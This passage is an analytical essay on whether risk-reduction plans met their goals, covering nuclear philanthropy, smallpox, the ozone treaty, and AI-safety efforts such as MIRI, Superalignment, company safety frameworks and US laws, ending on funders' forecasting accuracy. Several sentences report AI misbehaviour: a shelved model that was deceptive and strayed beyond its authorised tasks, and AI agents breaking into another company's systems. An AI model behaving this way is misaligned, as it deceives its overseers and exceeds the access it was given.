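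A change of leadership can help explain why the foundation left, but not why it was missing its targets. The president who launched the Big Bets had left by the end of 2019, and the nuclear programme's director left the following year. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* reports that all four bets launched under that president have ended or are winding down. That could reflect new priorities, but the bets were always meant to end. The nuclear programme, however, stopped earlier than planned, after the 2020 review, which suggests that the evaluation influenced the decision. It gave the board a reason to end this bet, though not necessarily to abandon a field the foundation had funded for more than three decades.

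### The Hewlett Foundation's earlier attempt

The Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder, ran a smaller nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014. It made 128 grants worth $24.7 million and set more than 100 policy targets, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Hewlett's staff judged that over 80% of the grants had met their targets. The evaluators doubted that this figure meant much, because grantees wrote the reports and could lose funding by admitting failure.

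ORS Impact looked for places where Hewlett had made a difference rather than counting how many policy goals the programme had achieved. It relied mostly on 35 interviews, only nine of them with people who were not grantees, funders, advisers or Hewlett staff. Grantees at first said their work on relations with China and within NATO had stalled. After further questions, interviewees described successes such as progress towards a common vocabulary between American and Chinese experts. This may be real progress, but evaluators usually find signs of success if they keep asking for them.

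Hewlett's strongest claim to success is that it helped to get New START through the US Senate. It funded advocacy and communications as well as research, and its money allowed one grantee, the Ploughshares Fund, to coordinate the campaign. The people interviewed thought this mattered a great deal and that the Senate might otherwise have rejected the treaty. Senators approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, when 65 would have been enough. The campaign decided the result only if at least seven of the 71 would otherwise have voted no. An evaluator could have investigated that by interviewing the wavering senators and their staff.

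If the campaign changed the result of the vote, $24.7 million was a small price for a treaty that limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for 15 years, even though it has since expired. Hewlett also had a clear advantage over MacArthur, because a government had already negotiated the treaty and the campaign only had to persuade enough of the 100 senators to approve it in a single vote.

In 2015, ORS Impact advised funders to pay less attention to final policy wins and more to earlier, less visible changes, such as better relationships with officials and stronger expertise. MacArthur's programme produced many of those changes, but the policy wins mostly did not follow. Interim progress is worth measuring, but it can't substitute for the final result without separate evidence that one leads to the other.

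### Smallpox, ozone and asteroids

The World Health Organization first resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959, mainly by vaccinating at least 80% of the population wherever the disease was spreading. Progress was slow, and in 1967 the organization restarted the campaign with more money and a ten-year deadline. The new plan still relied heavily on mass vaccination, but fieldworkers found a better method. In eastern Nigeria, a team that was short of vaccine searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, and the outbreaks stopped even though much of the population was unprotected. The programme adopted the method widely. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, ten months after the deadline.

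The evidence that the programme eradicated smallpox is about as strong as evidence for the effect of a global effort can be. Smallpox had no animal host and produced an obvious rash, so teams could trace an outbreak from person to person and watch it end after they vaccinated the contacts. Many richer countries had already eliminated the disease by themselves, but India had vaccinated for generations without eliminating it, then succeeded within about two years of starting an intensive search for cases.

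The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, which would have left CFC levels in the atmosphere rising. But the treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to tighten the rules. In 1990 they agreed to end production and to help poorer countries pay for the change, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Production and use of the controlled chemicals have since fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

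Air samples show that CFC levels stopped rising in the 1990s and have fallen since. How much of this the treaty caused depends on what industry would otherwise have done. In one well-known simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer disappears by 2065 without the treaty, but this assumes that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the ozone hole over Antarctica would have created pressure for more national bans. Still, firms had little reason to develop substitutes while their competitors could keep selling CFCs, so the treaty probably caused much of the decline. Air measurements also helped to enforce the treaty. In 2018, scientists reported that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then dropped.

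NASA's search for asteroids had the simplest plan. In 1998 the agency committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal about two years late. Astronomers can estimate how many are missing by checking what share of the asteroids found in a new search were already known. If a telescope spots 100 large asteroids and 90 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 90% complete. There is little doubt that NASA's effort caused this progress, since NASA-funded surveys made most of the discoveries.

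The survey lowered the estimated risk because none of the large asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. It would have lowered the actual risk only if it had found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth early enough for somebody to deflect it. In 2005, Congress set NASA a second target, to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By the deadline, NASA had found about 40%. The agency, the method of checking and the type of target were the same as for the first survey, but smaller asteroids are fainter and far more numerous, and NASA was slow to get the money for the space telescope it needed.

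### Three plans against weapons

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Congress renewed the programme for two decades. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, and by the programme's own count, more than 7,600 strategic warheads were eventually deactivated.

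That count overstates what the money achieved. A deactivated warhead has been removed from its missile but not necessarily dismantled. Russia had also promised large cuts under an arms treaty, and would have had to scrap many ageing missiles anyway. Ukraine disarmed partly for American money, but also because of security assurances and pressure from Washington and Moscow. The evidence is better for single operations. In 1994, for example, the removal of about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan meant that it could no longer be stolen from there. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made it harder to judge whether Ukraine's disarmament made the world safer.

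The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was far more ambitious. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The plan drew on a detailed technical report in which a committee of scientists and industrialists explained which activities were dangerous and why inspection alone would not control them.

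The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Some historians blame the plan's failure on Bernard Baruch's insistence on removing the veto, a demand that was not in the original report. Others think that Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, would have refused any terms that left the Americans with a head start. The second view seems more likely, though no later event can settle the question, and on either view the plan's technical detail did not solve the political problem.

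The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected.

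The Biological Weapons Convention did not cause American disarmament, since President Nixon had ended the US offensive programme in 1969. It may have strengthened the view that biological weapons are unacceptable and discouraged other countries from building them, but this is hard to show. It may also have backfired to some extent, if Soviet planners saw an advantage in having weapons that their rivals had given up. The eradication of smallpox created a similar opportunity. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that the programme produced smallpox virus by the ton after eradication, when countries had stopped vaccinating and people were losing their immunity.

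### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Plan | Measurable target | Few decision-makers | Working verification | Cheap for those who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Achieved |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Fairly few producers | Yes | Increasingly | Largely achieved |
| Large asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Achieved late |
| Nunn-Lugar | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, as America paid | Mostly achieved |
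| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | Only proposed | No | Rejected |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No | No | Not in Soviet eyes | Broken |
| MacArthur | Only for the stocks | No | Partly | No | 2025 target missed |

Having a measurable target doesn't reliably separate the successes from the failures, since the Baruch Plan had one and failed, and NASA missed its second target. Having few decision-makers isn't enough either. Only two governments really mattered to the Baruch Plan, while smallpox eradication succeeded with the help of dozens. Verification looks more important, but how easy it is depends partly on the danger. Anybody can see a smallpox rash, and CFCs show up in air samples, whereas a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. Demanding verification can also prevent an agreement, as the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan showed.

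The last feature fits best, because the plans succeeded where the people who had to act gave up little or were paid by somebody else. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox throughout the Cold War because neither lost anything by it. This would also explain why MacArthur's grantees could help close an overpriced plant but not persuade nuclear powers to give up their nuclear material. Under one purchase agreement, which ended in 2013, Russia did give up 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons, which it diluted and sold as fuel for American power stations.

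But cost is easier to judge afterwards. In 1987, many firms lacked good replacements for CFCs, and some warned that phasing them out would be very expensive. An assessor at the time might well have written "no" in that column. The treaty helped make substitutes cheap by guaranteeing a market for them.

The two most successful plans also changed a great deal. The smallpox programme found a better way to use its vaccine, and governments repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty. The details of the first versions were therefore a poor guide to what eventually worked. Both plans benefited from frequent, trustworthy feedback, from case reports and measurements of the air. A programme to prevent nuclear war gets very little such feedback, so it can follow a mistaken plan for years.

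Seven cases are too few to prove any of this. In the table, cheapness was present in all four successes and absent from all three failures. A feature present in four of the seven cases but unrelated to success would match the outcomes this perfectly only once in 35 times. But anyone studying these cases can think of many features and already knows the outcomes. Someone who tried 20 such features, all unrelated to success, would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − (34/35)²⁰).

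The choice of cases is an even bigger problem, since people remember the smallpox plan because it worked. International campaigns have also tried to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, Guinea worm and polio. The first four campaigns failed, and the last two are unfinished. The polio campaign has a measurable target and a cheap vaccine, yet it is a quarter of a century past its original deadline of 2000.

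## Have plans to reduce the risk from AI gone as their authors expected?

Most plans to reduce the risk from AI are too recent to judge conclusively, but several of their authors stated their goals in advance and later judged the results themselves. They mainly fear that people will build AI systems more capable than humans and lose control of them. Some plans relied on alignment, the technical work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Others were attempts to influence the companies that build AI or the governments that could regulate them.

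These plans come from prominent organisations that left a public record, and some are famous mainly because they went wrong. Because the sample isn't random, it can't be used to estimate a success rate, but it shows where plans of this kind tend to fail.

### MIRI changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian charity, has changed its plan several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build advanced AI. Within a few years he decided that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe.

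In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme, hoping to find a foundation for AI that people could understand well enough to direct. Today's AI systems learn by adjusting billions of numbers until their answers improve, and nobody fully understands the result. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute had made less concrete progress than it expected.

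Few organisations are this candid, but it is hard to learn much from the failure. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too difficult or the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI kept most of the research private. It also doesn't seem to have published milestones to show how far behind it was. Still, MIRI stopped the research after about three years, partly because it thought time was short. The founders in the trials who learned to test their business plans also gave up sooner, and the researchers counted that as a success.

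MIRI next tried to make an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI more likely, a plan its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Bourgon thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but he also thought the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says MIRI was more hopeful about such agreements only "relatively speaking". By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

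Some readers of Bourgon's announcement praised the change. Others asked whether a research institute could do political work, and one predicted that MIRI would gain little influence while discouraging people from technical research. MIRI has since reached a large audience, and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares became a bestseller in 2025. The institute's work has therefore drawn public attention, as planned, but no government has agreed to the halt.

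### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy planned to check later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks.

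Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but the grant's influence is much harder to establish. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not keep him out when staff and investors opposed the decision.

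Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years but doesn't seem to have published one. Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast before the attempt to remove Altman. He said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, and that OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He did not name a decision that the board seat had changed. He is also far from an independent judge of the grant. When Open Philanthropy made it, the organization disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them her brother Dario.

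The grant therefore bought access, as intended. Its main purpose was to make decisions safer, and it remains unclear whether access did so.

### Four years to solve alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself the much more precise goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a new team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a huge scale to do the remaining research. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It also said that a solution would have to include enough evidence to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety.

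The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, based on six sources, that the team never came close to receiving its share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike said publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind". According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point.

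The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total quadrupled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027.

The team published some research, including a paper in which it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, as a rough analogy for humans supervising a superintelligence. GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model. But the larger plan failed at its first step, before anyone could find out whether the science would work. Most sources told Kahn that the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence, but one said the team had been short from the start.

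OpenAI still has until July 2027 to meet its goal, and other teams there continue to work on alignment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising more testing of models under development. That may be sensible, but it differs from the plan OpenAI announced in 2023.

### A letter asking for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company in July 2023.

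Six months later the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the *Guardian* that he had never expected the companies to stop. He said the letter had still had more effect than he expected, and pointed to US Senate hearings and an AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold. If the aim was to start a debate, the letter may well have worked. But Tegmark said this after the companies had ignored the request, and organisers can call almost any campaign a success if they choose its goal afterwards.

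The letter's effect on the debate is uncertain too. ChatGPT had appeared four months earlier, and politicians were already paying attention to AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. An evaluator would need to ask the officials who arranged the hearings and the summit what persuaded them and when.

### What the companies promised

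Most leading AI companies now have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards they will add when their models develop certain dangerous abilities. For instance, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would have to make it hard for users to trick the model into doing so. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such policies. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

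The two best-known policies have since become more flexible:

| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fall behind | February 2026: consider a delay if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant; publish regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: release highly capable models with sufficient safeguards; may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |

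Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company would not have helped anyone if it had stopped training models. Some revisions added to the rules rather than loosening them. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people or might resist human control.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, assessed the frameworks that July in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that he and METR had never meant companies to stop while their rivals carried on, and that METR's original proposal had an exception for this case. The frameworks were meant to push companies to prepare safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and he thought they had done both to some extent. Anthropic's security team got more staff because it could not otherwise meet the new policy,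 and the company built filters against requests for help with weapons. But he also said that some companies had made promises they would not keep.

That defence is partly fair, since METR did publish the exception. But the public could rely only on what the companies wrote, and Anthropic's first policy promised a pause. The frameworks have therefore been better at organising safety work inside a company than at limiting what it builds. Karnofsky has an interest in that distinction, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president.

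There is better evidence from late 2026 that internal rules can restrain a company. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This confirms an important link in the theory of change, that a failed test can lead a company to accept a loss. The loss was limited, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company also has commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its customers, so the safety standard may not have been the only reason for the decision.

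Outsiders can now check more of this work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four groups may publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise, but they don't let the evaluators stop a release. METR is also partly checking a system that it helped to design.

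### From promises to laws

Voluntary frameworks influenced legislation. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill requiring developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. Developers who failed to take reasonable care would have faced legal action. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, which Wiener called a setback. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

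This is the clearest case of a step going as planned, because Karnofsky and METR had hoped that lawmakers would borrow from the frameworks. But the California law mostly holds companies to policies they write themselves. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies with billions in revenue.

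In Congress, safety groups have so far been better at blocking laws than at passing them. They joined a broad alliance against a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte offered a compromise. Their draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre, but it would also have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

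Leicht explains in *The Flood* that these groups expected a better deal if they waited. Leicht thought the draft would probably have failed anyway, but feared that the attacks would discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. The groups' expectation looks fairly good so far. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's own revised bill, though it sets no binding federal safety standards. The groups don't deserve all the credit, since the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress. None of the proposals is law yet, and any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

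### How far did each plan get?

| Plan | Furthest step with good evidence | Next step, not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 research | Several years of work | A usable foundation for safe AI |
| MIRI's campaign for a halt | Public attention | An international agreement |
| Grant to OpenAI | A seat on the board | Safer decisions because of it |
| Superalignment | A team and some published research | The promised computing power |
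| Pause letter | Thousands of signatures and wide coverage | A pause |
| Company frameworks | New safeguards and a shelved model | A lower risk of catastrophe |
| State laws | Legal duties to publish and report | Safer conduct because of the laws |
| Federal bills | Detailed proposals | A law |

None of these events shows that existential risk has fallen. The shelved model comes closest, because it behaved badly in tests and OpenAI did not release it to the public. But nobody has shown that it could have caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI went on developing more capable models.

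Like MacArthur's nuclear programme, most of the plans stalled when they needed someone else to give something up. OpenAI's managers would not give up the computing power, and no company would stop training while its rivals continued. MIRI's research programme is the exception, since it needed nobody's permission and failed at the research itself.

### Did safety work speed up dangerous AI?

Critics argue that some efforts to make AI safe have backfired by helping to create the companies now racing to build it. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to one of their first investors. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021, several OpenAI researchers who worried about safety left to found Anthropic. Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Forbes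 India reports that his stake was worth about $500 million by late 2025, that he and Tuna have moved it into a non-profit vehicle, and that they own no part of OpenAI.

Safety researchers also supplied some of the technology. Christiano and others developed a method of training AI systems on human judgements of their answers, partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The company then used the method to make ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. Christiano has argued that the research still did more good than harm, partly because others would soon have developed the method anyway.

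The usual reply to the critics is that if safety-minded people had stayed away, others would have built the same systems with less care. Altman made this argument to Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI. He wrote that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his concerns avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win and would take over most of the investment and talent.

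There is good evidence that others would have built such systems eventually. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, and the company had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. Companies with no special concern for safety, including several in China, have since produced strong models.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably made today's systems arrive sooner, though nobody can say with any confidence by how much. Google had kept its chatbot from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation, and rushed out a competitor only after ChatGPT's success. Researchers who later founded Anthropic had also helped show that larger models would keep improving, which encouraged companies to spend more on them. Anthropic did show some restraint at first, as it had a working version of its Claude model in 2022 but didn't release it to the public until after ChatGPT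 came out.

The money is easier to trace than the talent. OpenAI has said that, as a non-profit, it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of it. OpenAI might still have replaced the grant easily by asking other donors for more or seeking investors sooner. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, over 30 times the size of the grant.

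Whether founding a careful AI company is worthwhile depends on how much it shortens the time left to prepare and how much safer it makes the technology. Suppose each extra year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A company that brings powerful AI forward by two years then adds two points of risk. If it builds a third of the most powerful systems, it must cut the risk from those systems by the equivalent of six points to offset this. That calculation is too favorable to the company if a single careless rival can cause a catastrophe, because its own safe models don't make its rivals' models any safer. The company would then have to persuade its rivals to copy its safeguards or help bring in laws that bind everyone.

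The frameworks and state laws show that such influence is possible. Critics can answer that the same companies also pushed each other to move faster. Comparing these companies with developers that had other motives can't settle the dispute, because all of them copied each other's safety practices and responded to each other's releases.

Karnofsky thinks that people who work on AI should not be at all sure they are helping. Alignment research could give companies false confidence, draw effort away from a better method or help a small group seize power. He told 80,000 Hours that, over the very long run, the odds that a project does good rather than harm are probably worse than 51 to 49. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60 to 40 was reasonable for some technical work judged over the next few decades, though he expected most of it to make no difference.

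Suppose a project will either lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. If the odds are 60 to 40 that it lowers the risk, the average reduction is 0.02 points. At 51 to 49, the average reduction is 0.002 points, a tenth as much. At 49 to 51, the project raises the risk on average. Nobody can estimate these odds precisely enough to tell 51 to 49 from 49 to 51.

An impartial verdict is also hard to find, because much of the money for safety work comes from the AI industry's success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving already funds some groups that investigate AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop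 It*, argues more broadly that effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, has grown too close to the companies. These ties give many of the people best placed to notice that a plan has backfired a reason not to look, though they don't prove that anyone's judgement is wrong.

### Could a safety measure make the eventual disaster worse?

Some philosophers think safety measures could backfire even if they work as intended. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now than to help her reach a height that would kill her.

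Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. If all four are true, we should not adopt these safety measures.

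An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, which causing damage doesn't require. Even if powerful AI helps to protect us, they expect protection to fall behind the danger at some point, and a single lapse could cause a catastrophe.

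Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, for example by containing a system that has gone wrong. The philosophers reply that these methods have the same weaknesses, and that any delay they cause still gives AI time to grow more powerful. They allow for exceptions, because some measures that help AI grow more powerful could also limit the damage when it fails, just as handles fixed to a rock would help a climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she fell.

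A third group wants to judge the whole future, not just the first failure. They argue that people might learn from a disaster, or that AI's benefits might outweigh it. They also argue that if a catastrophe is coming whatever we do, we should at least prevent the smaller disasters on the way. The philosophers doubt that people would learn fast enough or that anyone can weigh such uncertain benefits. They add that a later catastrophe isn't certain, and that a small disaster might make it less likely.

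The argument holds even if failure is uncertain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI kills 10,000 people early on, and shocked governments then keep it weak forever. With the measure, there is a 95% chance that AI never fails and a 5% chance that it later kills a billion people. The measure will probably work, but it raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 50 million.

That result depends almost entirely on what governments do after the early disaster. If they let development continue, the later danger remains whether or not anyone adopted the measure, and the measure saves 10,000 lives. The argument also applies much better to some safety work than to the rest. Training on human judgements fits it well, because it made AI more useful and helped companies develop it further. A test that leads a company to shelve a model can instead stop development.

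People have not responded to small disasters in a consistent way. Tuna told Forbes India that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence. But the Soviet Union hid the cause of the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and continued its weapons programme. AI had a minor test of this kind in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, one of them funded by Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. It went on releasing more powerful models.

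## Can funders tell in advance which projects will work?

Some funders write down how they expect a plan to turn out before they fund it, so that people can check their judgement later. The largest published record comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which made the grant to OpenAI. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the proposal, each with a probability and a deadline. They later mark each one true or false.

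### What the largest funder predicted

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that they had marked true or false. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a charity would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by a set date. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant.

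| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 21–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 41–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 61–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 81–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The staff's stated probabilities mostly matched the results, except among the events they were surest of, where only five of eight happened. Prieto's method gives a plausible range of about 35% to 83% for the true rate. That whole range is below 90%, so the staff were probably overconfident about these events, but eight cases are too few to show by how much.

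The overall Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. In a talk on the same data, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened, which was about half the time. Miscalibration was close to zero. Resolution was well below its maximum of 0.25, so the predictions only weakly separated events that happened from events that didn't. Someone could get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do.

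Sorting applicants that accurately would still help a foundation. Suppose it has 100 applicants, half of whom would succeed, and enough money for 50. It would fund about 25 successes if it chose at random and about 35 if it could sort them this well. The real gain is probably smaller, because this estimate assumes that picking a good project is no harder than predicting a milestone.

Resolution may be low partly because staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspects that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know, whereas good resolution takes research into each question. Untrained volunteers in a forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged 0.150. They answered different questions and could revise their answers, so the scores don't show who was better.

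The audit has several possible biases. Staff chose their own questions and usually scored their own answers, so they could have picked events that were easy to predict or given themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. They had also scored only 55% of the predictions that had come due. Some of the rest were too vague to score, and most belonged to grants that Open Philanthropy might renew, and those grants may have gone better or worse than average.

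A more basic limitation is that the questions covered everything Open Philanthropy paid for, including farm animal welfare, and were mostly about milestones. None of the published examples is about whether a risk fell. Prieto also points out that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. A funder could get three of four predictions right about a grant that failed, if it correctly predicted that the biosecurity group would hire two researchers, publish its paper and hold a workshop, but wrongly predicted that companies would adopt the screening.

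Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a later audit. In February 2026 it announced in an update to a *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting that it was winding down its fund for forecasting projects. It says its grantmakers use forecasts internally.

### A funder that goes back to check

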